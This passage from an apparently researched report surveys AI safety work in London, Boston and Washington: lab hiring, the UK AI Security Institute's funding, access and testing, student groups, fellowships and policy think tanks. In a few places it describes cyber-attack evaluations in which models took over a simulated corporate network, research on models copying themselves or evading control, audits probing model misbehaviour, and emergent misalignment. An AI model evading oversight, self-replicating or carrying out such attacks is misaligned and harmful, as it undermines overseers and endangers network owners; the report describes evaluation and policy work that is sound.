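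These numbers cover all employees, and the larger ones are planned capacity, so they can't be added to a count of safety researchers. The reporting on the two expansions gives no separate figure for safety staff. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* has the closest figure, around 30 OpenAI researchers in London in February 2026, but they worked on all subjects, including the company's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI said the London hub's work would include developing safe models.

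A company can have a huge London office but only a few dozen people working on the most serious dangers of AI. City AM puts Google DeepMind's British workforce at about 2,000, while the company's AGI safety team had at most 50 members when last counted, and some of those were probably in California. Anthropic gives safety a larger place in its research than most of its competitors do, so its share may be higher. Even so, its 800 seats don't imply even 100 new safety jobs.

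The companies mostly cite skilled people as their reason for choosing London. OpenAI points to Britain's universities and its strength in machine learning and the sciences. Bursa's *Anthropic îşi extinde operaţiunile în Marea Britanie*, a Romanian report that relays an interview with CNBC, includes a reason related to safety. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe and nearby regions, said that Britain has institutions that understand the importance of AI safety, as well as a strong supply of talent. Companies tend to praise any host country this way, but Anthropic works closely with AISI, so being a short journey away has some practical value.

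Politics also helped. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and British officials saw an opportunity. Eastern Eye, citing the Financial Times, reports that they proposed a larger London office and a second stock market listing. London is evidently attractive as a place to employ researchers even when the computers they use are elsewhere. In the same month that OpenAI announced its new office, it confirmed that it had paused Stargate UK, a plan to build large computing facilities in Britain, because of energy costs and regulation.

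### Can anyone else afford the researchers?

British employers have complained that these companies outbid them. Constantin says American firms are driving up pay for the engineers that British startups are trying to hire. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from the company's accounts that it spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff. Most of that was salaries and share awards. This is the cost to the company, not take-home pay, and a few very large share awards could have pulled up the average. Even so, the average employee cost OpenAI almost as much that year as Open Philanthropy gave LISA in its three grants combined.

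The fiercest bidding for staff, though, may be between American companies. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told City AM that the company had hired from Google DeepMind and would offer pay "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering". Senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can already earn well over £1 million a year. DeepMind started in London, but its parent company can match almost any offer, unlike a charity or a startup with a few million pounds in the bank.

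The effect on AI safety is harder to judge, since the complaints come mainly from ordinary technology firms. A researcher who leaves Apollo for Anthropic's London safety team still works on safety in London, and may have better models to study. LISA's founders would call that a good outcome. It is less clearly good for groups that check the companies from outside, because they lose an experienced tester to a company that needs testing. If the same researcher instead takes a job making Codex faster, AI safety loses someone altogether, even though the number of AI workers in London stays the same.

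## What did the UK AI Security Institute add to London?

The British government began employing AI safety researchers in 2023, when it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* explains the case for such a body, which is that a company's tests of its own models are not enough for proper oversight, so governments need credible results from outside the company. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. DeepMind already employed safety researchers in London, and LISA gave independent researchers a place to work, but AISI put a testing team inside the government.

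Within 11 weeks, according to the AI Security Institute's own record, the Taskforce had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge, agreed on four research partnerships, and formed an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. By the end of October 2023 it had tripled its research capacity and hired senior people from OpenAI.

That November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 29 signatories of the summit's declaration, including China, promised to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Britain then launched the institute as the first state body for evaluating the safety of advanced AI. Rachovitsa counts seven more countries that set up their own institutes within two years, including the United States, Japan and India.

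By February 2024 the institute had hired another 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. In April it made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available to anyone. Later that year it and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### What the new name changed

The change from "safety" to "security" appeared to narrow the institute's job. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, takes security to mean protection against outside threats and malicious people, whereas safety also covers unintended harm. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, had also questioned whether the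 institute's staff should study freedom of expression, bias or discrimination.

Rachovitsa goes further and argues that the institute now focuses only on security risks. That is hard to reconcile with the research areas the institute listed in 2026. They include alignment, the control of systems that are somewhat misaligned, and autonomy, which covers whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. All of these dangers could arise without a human attacker. The list also includes human influence and societal resilience, two subjects for which she expected the new agenda to leave little room, though their headings on a web page do not show how many people work on them.

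Ministers have also kept loss of control within the institute's remit. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 how the government defined loss of control, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to AISI's research. The renaming therefore changed little for researchers worried about AI systems escaping human control, but those who study whether recruitment software discriminates against women would probably now have to work elsewhere.

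### How a test happens

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements under which developers give it access before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Companies do not have to agree, wait for the results or fix what the testers find, and the institute cannot block a release. In October 2026 Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no means of enforcing this. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to consider stronger protections under a cybersecurity bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Such rules would help the government learn about accidents, but would not by themselves give AISI a right to test models.

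Companies have some reason to cooperate anyway. They get testing from experts who work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and they presumably earn some political goodwill. In return, AISI gets to see both the models and how the companies develop them.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes how one of the testing teams works. Staff first turn a vague worry into a question that an experiment can answer, and decide what would count as success. They then put the model through two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in software to recover a hidden string of text, the "flag". In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the model must link many steps into one long attack. The testers use Inspect to give a model tools, hold long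 exchanges with it, and have another model grade its answers.

The results go to the government and its partners, and the developer can use them in its own safety decisions. AISI also publishes some of its findings.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations because it considered the model too powerful for general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and much better on long simulated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of an entire simulated corporate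 network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

The testers made the task easier than a real attack in some important ways. They told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, according to the institute's words in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The network had no security monitoring and nobody defending it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The results are more worrying for a small firm with neglected computers than for a bank with a good security team.

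Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. Kumail Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on a second range, Cooling Tower. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

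AISI also uses these tests in its longer-running estimate of how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports, though it was unclear whether the pace had changed again or the two models were a one-time jump.

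The findings reached ministers within days. On 15 April, just over a week after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to the country's business leaders, warning that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). According to Quinn, they cited AISI's tests as evidence that these abilities were doubling every four months, and urged firms to adopt the official guidance on basic security. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which helps the institute's findings reach ministers.

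Members of Parliament have had a harder time getting a meeting with the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that almost two months after the committee asked to meet in July, the institute had still not confirmed.

### Staff and money

AISI grew from more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 by 2026, at least twice the last published size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. It may well have become London's largest employer of AI safety researchers, but the comparison is rough because many of its technical staff study how criminals might misuse AI, and DeepMind's figure may not include people who do that work. Some of AISI's technical staff also work outside London, in San Francisco or other British cities.

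The institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but a 2025 plan from the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) applies that figure only to 2025/26. The allocation then falls to £60 million a year until 2029/30. The £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 matches the total for those four later years, so it is not a separate sum. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", and after inflation a flat £60 million would buy a little less each year.

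The Budget of 28 October 2026 improved this considerably. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual total to about £100 million.

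| Period | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Technical staff | More than 30 | AI Security Institute |
| 2026 | Technical staff | More than 100 | AI Security Institute |
| 2025/26 | Annual budget | £66 million | DSIT |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned annual budget | £60 million | DSIT |
| October 2026 | Additional award | £120 million, period not announced | HM Treasury |

According to an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, the equivalent American agency has a budget of $10 million a year. AISI's £66 million is more than six times that, even before converting to dollars.

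The technology industry supported the increase. techUK's *Budget Bytes* notes that the trade body had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury. Its support is slightly awkward because AISI tests the industry's products, though companies might reasonably prefer a tester with enough staff and expertise. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. AISI may therefore have to share part of its field with the new unit.

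### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds outside research. Its first grant program, for what it calls systemic safety, offered up to £200,000 per project and made 20 awards in April 2025. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects funded by its larger Alignment Project and said that new partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million. Even if those 60 projects received all of it, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two but not to cover the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

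The £27 million includes both public money and contributions from partners. Some of it will probably be spent outside London, because AISI describes its grants as a way to speed up research globally. The Alignment Project is therefore stronger evidence that London is becoming more important as a source of funding than that the number of researchers there is growing. It also gives alignment researchers another funder to apply to besides Coefficient Giving.

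### Why join the civil service?

Several of AISI's leaders gave up senior jobs in companies or universities. Leung had led a governance team at OpenAI. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Irving, who has since left AISI, published his reasons for joining in October 2024 and encouraged other technical people to join too.

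AISI's staff did not join for the pay, since a good machine learning engineer could earn far more elsewhere in London. Most offers in 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000, and AISI could reach the top of that range only by adding a technical allowance of about £70,000 to a base salary of about £75,000.

AISI offers applicants early access to models from several competing companies, which a researcher at any one of those companies would not normally have. It also promises plenty of computing power, chances to publish, and freedom to follow research ideas "without product pressure". Staff work with the prime minister's adviser and can hope to influence what governments do. Someone who had spent years writing papers about dangerous AI that few officials read might accept a large pay cut for that chance.

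Getting hired can be slow, however. The August 2026 post required security clearance, and AISI told applicants they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but a researcher who has just moved to Britain could find it much easier to get a desk at LISA than a job at AISI.

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, in addition to its London offices near Parliament. It wanted to hire more skilled people, work closely with its American counterpart and have more contact with the wider AI research community. These are sensible reasons, but they also suggest that London could not attract everyone the institute wanted.

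### Access that others can withdraw

Voluntary access worked well for about two and a half years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from the latest versions of both models.

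On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organizations but not to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes De Zoete's reply, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

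His argument is partly persuasive. If rival companies reach similar abilities at about the same time, ministers can use a test of one leading model to estimate what the others can do. But each company builds its own safeguards, so a test of Astra cannot reveal a weakness that only Mythos 5.1 has.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official defended it to Politico by saying "they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now twice within a month declined to submit a model for testing. De Zoete's reply had relied on good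 relations with the companies, but these were little help once the companies' own government objected.

A law might not have protected the institute. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer caught between the British and American governments might release its model in Britain later, or not at all. The American agency is far smaller, but its government has authority over the companies themselves, which Britain can't gain by spending more.

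AISI's dependence on ministers is less dramatic, but it may matter more over time. In 2025 it was a directorate of a government department, and the renaming showed how quickly ministers could change its public priorities. The institute points to long-term funding commitments, but DSIT called the figures in its plan a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that was not delivering what it expected. Oxford's philosophy faculty had similar power over FHI. AISI is in a stronger position than FHI was as long as ministers want its advice, and the October award suggests they do.

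On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports that the White House had backed down. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that anyone who relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

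## What has grown in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts?

AI safety work in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, depends mostly on students and their professors. Student groups at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruit newcomers, the nonprofit Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) trains them and handles the groups' money, and university laboratories give some of them research to do. Boston has no safety employer the size of AISI or Google DeepMind's safety team.

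The area's first well-known safety organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is older than the student groups and CBAI. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark started it in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and two Boston graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it with a public event at MIT that May. Early the next year, FLI held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI spent the money on grants to researchers at many institutions, not on a laboratory of its own in Boston. It later turned mainly to policy and advocacy, and is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Krakovna moved to DeepMind in London.

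### From a reading group to a job

The Harvard AI Safety Team began in the spring of 2022 and is now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) started the same year. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a group of about 15 students who read papers together once a week grew into two large organizations within three months. More than 230 people applied to an introductory reading group that fall. About 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote the update.

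The organizers blamed themselves for some of the dropouts. Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. MIT lost more people than Harvard, perhaps because MAIA had no office and met in classrooms all over campus. Other choices worked better. The organizers advertised alignment more as an interesting technical problem than as a moral duty, and they had people do the reading over a meal during the meeting so that nobody started the discussion unprepared.

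Newcomers still usually start in a reading group. *Get Involved*, from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), describes eight weekly meetings of about ten people with two facilitators, free dinner and no homework. Harvard's technical version gets more than 100 applicants a semester and accepts around half, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. People who finish MIT's course can apply for MAIA membership, which comes with computing power, weekly discussions of new research and 24-hour access to an office. They can also take ARENA, the engineering course that runs at LISA in London. Independent researchers and students from other universities can become members too if they live near Boston.

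The next step is a project with a mentor. In the fall of 2022 the groups matched 20 students with researchers. One organizer guessed that the matching had produced six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer had told students that some projects probably wouldn't help alignment but would be good practice. A student with no publications needs that practice, and a mentor who has watched a student work for a semester can write a much better reference than someone who has only seen a transcript.

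Students also meet employers at weekend retreats. The two retreats in 2022 drew 85 people, including guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. CAIAC, a student group that attended a joint Harvard and MIT workshop in April 2025, says the speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. These events give Boston students some of the contact with employers that they would otherwise have to move to Berkeley for.

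Samuel Marks's career shows how the steps can connect. He organized the 2022 reading group, was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, and then joined Anthropic. By September 2026 he led its Cognitive Oversight team, according to Fortune (2026). He also spoke at the 2025 workshop.

It is harder to tell how much research the groups have caused. MIT AI Alignment counts more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. *AISST’s 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), from the AI Safety Student Team, lists over 24 papers and policy works from that summer. But the list includes three papers on medical scans by a postdoc who belonged to the group, and many members spent the summer in San Francisco, London or Washington. Some of these people would have written the same papers without joining a group.

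### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Four people, including Kuhan Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin, who had run the 2022 retreats, announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) that December. CBAI said the area needed more office space, advanced programs, research, community events, internships and jobs. Its first big project was a winter machine learning bootcamp with a curriculum from Redwood.

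Open Philanthropy has paid for much of what followed. It has published at least nine grants to CBAI, worth almost $3.6 million in total. Nearly two-thirds of this was for the student groups, including $1.17 million toward running both and $612,470 for MAIA's office and other costs. CBAI is the groups' fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and manages money for them. A student club that changes leaders every year or two would find it hard to manage a million-dollar grant, so CBAI's permanent staff are useful for more than teaching. The arrangement also leaves both groups and their sponsor dependent on one funder, much as LISA is.

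CBAI started its research fellowship in the summer of 2025. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a $350,000 grant for up to 15 fellows, or about $23,000 each if every place was filled. Each fellow got an $8,000 stipend, plus housing, meals, computing power and help from research managers.

| Fellowship | Length | Places | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Two months | Up to 15 | $8,000 |
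| Spring 2026 | Ten weeks | Up to 15 | $8,000 |
| Summer 2026 | Nine weeks | 30 | $10,000 |

The figure of 30 comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), an automated listing, but it fits CBAI's plan to double the cohort. If CBAI filled both 2026 programs in the table, it trained about 45 fellows, compared with MATS's average of about 110 a year.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* describes a program in which fellows work full-time from an office in Harvard Square and meet a mentor for one or two hours a week. Fellows with a mentor nearby are expected to spend at least a day a week in the mentor's laboratory. Each fellow can use up to $10,000 of computing power. About half of the first cohort received money to continue for another one to four months, which suggests that two months was too short for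 many of the projects. Applicants need permission to work in the United States, and CBAI doesn't sponsor visas, so the fellowship isn't an alternative to London for researchers who can't get that permission on their own.

CBAI also runs CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp based on ARENA. Its first edition brought 20 people to Cambridge, including some from Australia, Vietnam and Argentina. *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, an account by one participant, praises the teaching assistants and the pair programming, done with almost no help from AI. It also says that the course was so packed that it was easy to get lost in details, and that the final project was too rushed. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists New York as the site of CAMBRIA's July 2026 cohort.

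### The university laboratories

Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. He did his doctorate at Berkeley, where he worked with Stuart Russell on how machines might learn what people want. His move away from California is unusual, since people usually move there.

A paper from 2024 shows how closely the student groups and laboratories can work together. Carson Ezell, a Harvard undergraduate in AISST, was a first author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* with Stephen Casper, a doctoral student in Hadfield-Menell's group. Their co-authors included Hadfield-Menell, Tegmark and David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern. The paper compares what an outside auditor can learn from three kinds of access:

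- **Black-box:** the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- **White-box:** the auditor can also examine the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and its internal activity.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor can see how the company built the model, including its training data.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues review existing research and conclude that black-box access, the usual arrangement, is too weak for a serious audit. An auditor who can only ask the model questions may never think of the one that makes it misbehave. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model toward a bad answer, and use that to guide the search. The review doesn't include a trial in which rival teams audited the same model with different access, but its argument is still strong because an auditor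 with white-box access can run every black-box test as well. It is harder to persuade companies to allow this access, since a stolen copy of the weights would do them great harm.

Bau's group at Northeastern studies the internal workings of language models. Marks worked there before he went to Anthropic, and he, Bau and several members of AISST tested sparse autoencoders, the method that Google DeepMind's team later largely abandoned. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside an ordinary language model, so nobody can tell how many the method has missed. The researchers therefore studied models trained on records of chess and Othello games, in which the position of every piece is known at every point. They then checked how much of the board they could reconstruct from the concepts that the autoencoder had found.

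The autoencoders recovered much of the board, but less than simple detectors that the researchers had trained to look for particular pieces, so the model contained some information that the autoencoders missed. The team also introduced "p-annealing", a way to train autoencoders that takes little compute and gradually changes the penalty for using many concepts at once. Researchers can use the test to compare versions of the method, but a version that works on a chess model could still fail on a model that discusses medicine and politics.

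Bau's group also helped create NNsight, free software for examining and altering a model's internal activity, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers use NNsight on large models running on shared computers. University groups can therefore study models they can't afford to run themselves.

Tegmark's own group at MIT, which he turned from cosmology to AI, studies how neural networks learn and represent information. One of his doctoral students, Eric Michaud, started a reading group on the science of deep learning at MAIA in 2022. It had about eight regulars and struggled to attract newcomers, but the organizers found it useful for generating research ideas. Tegmark is also MAIA's faculty advisor.

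The Kempner Institute at Harvard has a much broader purpose. Its *Annual Report* (2025) describes bringing faculty, fellows and students together to study natural and artificial intelligence, under headings such as "The Science of AI" and "AI and the Brain". Some of that work may help people understand dangerous models, but counting all the institute's staff as safety researchers would greatly exaggerate the size of the field in Boston.

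Harvard also began teaching AI safety for credit in the fall of 2025, when the computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a graduate course. He wrote in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that places were limited and that applicants from Harvard or MIT had to reproduce a version of a recent experiment on "emergent misalignment". In such experiments, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. This entry task requires more technical work than the student groups' introductory meetings do over eight weeks.

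### Does Boston keep the people it trains?

Many people appear to leave the area when they take a full-time safety job. MAIA says its members and alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood, the AI Futures Project (which forecasts how AI will develop) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart. CBAI says fellows from its first cohort have joined Redwood, Constellation and Goodfire, an interpretability company. None of these organizations has its main office in Boston, and most are in the Bay Area.

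Individual careers look similar. Luke Bailey finished at Harvard in 2024 and started a doctorate at Stanford. Benjamin Edelman finished a Harvard doctorate the same year and was about to become a fellow at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Some students have left before graduating. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared that AI might kill everyone before she could finish, and now works for the Center for AI Safety. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she has no plans to return.

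These examples aren't enough to estimate a rate, because the groups have good reason to advertise alumni at famous employers and less reason to feature someone who stays at MIT for another five years. AI Safety Student Team shows alumni employers as a row of logos, with no numbers. Boston may keep many of the people who want academic careers even if it loses most of those who want to work elsewhere.

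Someone who wants to stay can apply to relatively few places:

- **CBAI** has advertised jobs in operations at $84,000 to $90,000 a year and in program design at $100,000 to $125,000. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* said it would quadruple its staff in 2026.
- **The universities** employ postdocs, fellows and research engineers, though only some work on safety. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, has also offered research assistant jobs alongside its work on AI agents and governance.
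- **Anthropic** has advertised for an insider risk investigator in Boston, New York or Washington, on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

An insider risk investigator looks for threats from a company's own staff, such as an employee who might steal a model. This security work is useful, but it would not suit most people who had spent a summer studying interpretability in Harvard Square. Google DeepMind's safety team has offered jobs in several cities, but not in Boston.

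The student groups' funders may not mind the departures. The Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes how Open Philanthropy set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from inside. By that standard, a graduate who leaves MAIA for Anthropic is a success. But each experienced researcher who leaves Boston is one fewer mentor for the next group of students there.

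### Is a dedicated center "long overdue"?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Boston among the cities that already have a shared office for safety work or one friendly to it, though a comment under the essay calls a new center there "long overdue". The evidence mostly supports the essay. CBAI has an office in Harvard Square and MAIA has its own, and together they house students, fellows and independent researchers. The two groups also run courses, retreats and public events. CBAI and FAR.AI planned an invitation-only *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for September 2026 to draw more local academics into the field.

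The comment is more convincing if it refers to a center like LISA or Constellation, where established organizations work side by side. The essay says a good center should house new organizations as they grow and give desks to people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. Some CBAI fellows started their own research group, but CBAI's published programs are mainly for people in training. More desks would not give graduates jobs, since Boston has few safety organizations to fill an office. But they could help someone who already works for METR or Redwood and would rather live in Boston, if their employer allows it.

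## How did Washington become the center for policy work?

AI safety groups came to Washington to be near Congress and the federal agencies, and Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, paid for much of their early growth. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. That was about ten times its 2016 grant to CHAI in Berkeley.

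Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists founders whom security officials would already take seriously. The director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. His colleagues included a former CIA specialist in Chinese technology and a former chief judge of the military's appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing while affiliated with Oxford's governance researchers.

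Open Philanthropy believed that security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. A country can lead in AI and still suffer a terrible accident, and racing to stay ahead could make one more likely. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might do harm by attracting regulation too early, yet critics later accused the funder of pushing Congress toward regulation.

Open Philanthropy had also said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million that August, on top of $8 million in January. By then CSET had received more than $100 million, enough to operate through 2025.

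### How a think tank affects policy

A think tank's influence depends on whether officials use its work. Analysts describe a problem and a few practical ways to address it, then brief congressional staff, and a committee may invite them to testify. Some later take government jobs, where they can act on their own advice. CSET planned from the start to train people for these jobs as well as to write reports.

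Congressional staff often need help with AI policy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company briefings tend to fill the gap when nobody else does.

RAND, a large research organization that Matheny went on to lead, is a strong example of this kind of access. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article, describes a plan by RAND's Jeff Alstott to require licenses for the most advanced AI systems. In April 2023 Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND said the document was not final, and Alstott stressed that it was not a RAND report. That September he testified to a Senate panel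 alongside CSET's Dewey Murdick. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Alstott had the senators' attention, but Congress has not required licenses. Matheny claimed more success with the executive branch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. He was in a good position to know, but he was describing his own organization's success to its staff.

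### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who understand technology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, co-founded it in 2022 with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave it another $11.8 million in 2023.

Applicants can be new graduates or senior professionals and need no policy experience, but they must have permission to work in the United States and be willing to live near the capital. Horizon set a deadline of 30 August 2026 for people starting work in 2027. Those it selects get ten weeks of part-time online training, then look for a host in a federal agency, Congress or a think tank. Most receive several offers, according to Opportunity Desk (2025).

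Horizon pays each fellow's salary for one or two years. The host supervises and directs the work but doesn't pay for it. Fellows in the 2026 cohort were to receive $113,000 a year, or $75,000 if they were junior, plus $15,000 toward health care. For 2027, Horizon advertised salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, which makes the program more realistic for engineers with expenses such as a mortgage.

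By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more that year. Most work on AI or biotechnology, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy found one early fellow who specialized in space. Hosts have included the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND and the Brookings Institution. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

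Horizon also runs a part-time program for people who aren't ready for a placement or don't want one. Its first two groups had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 to career grants for them.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement, claims that a "large majority" of fellows stay in policy and public service after the fellowship. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when fewer fellows had finished, that all of them had stayed. It interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but it still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

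TechCongress, an older program that Open Philanthropy did not create, offers a rough comparison. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in Congress since it began about a decade ago, and that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service or nonprofits. Horizon's result sounds better, but the two programs count careers differently, and both report their own results. People who apply to spend a year or two in a government office also tend to want a policy career already, so nobody can tell how many careers Horizon changed without knowing what rejected applicants did.

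### Who should pay a senator's adviser?

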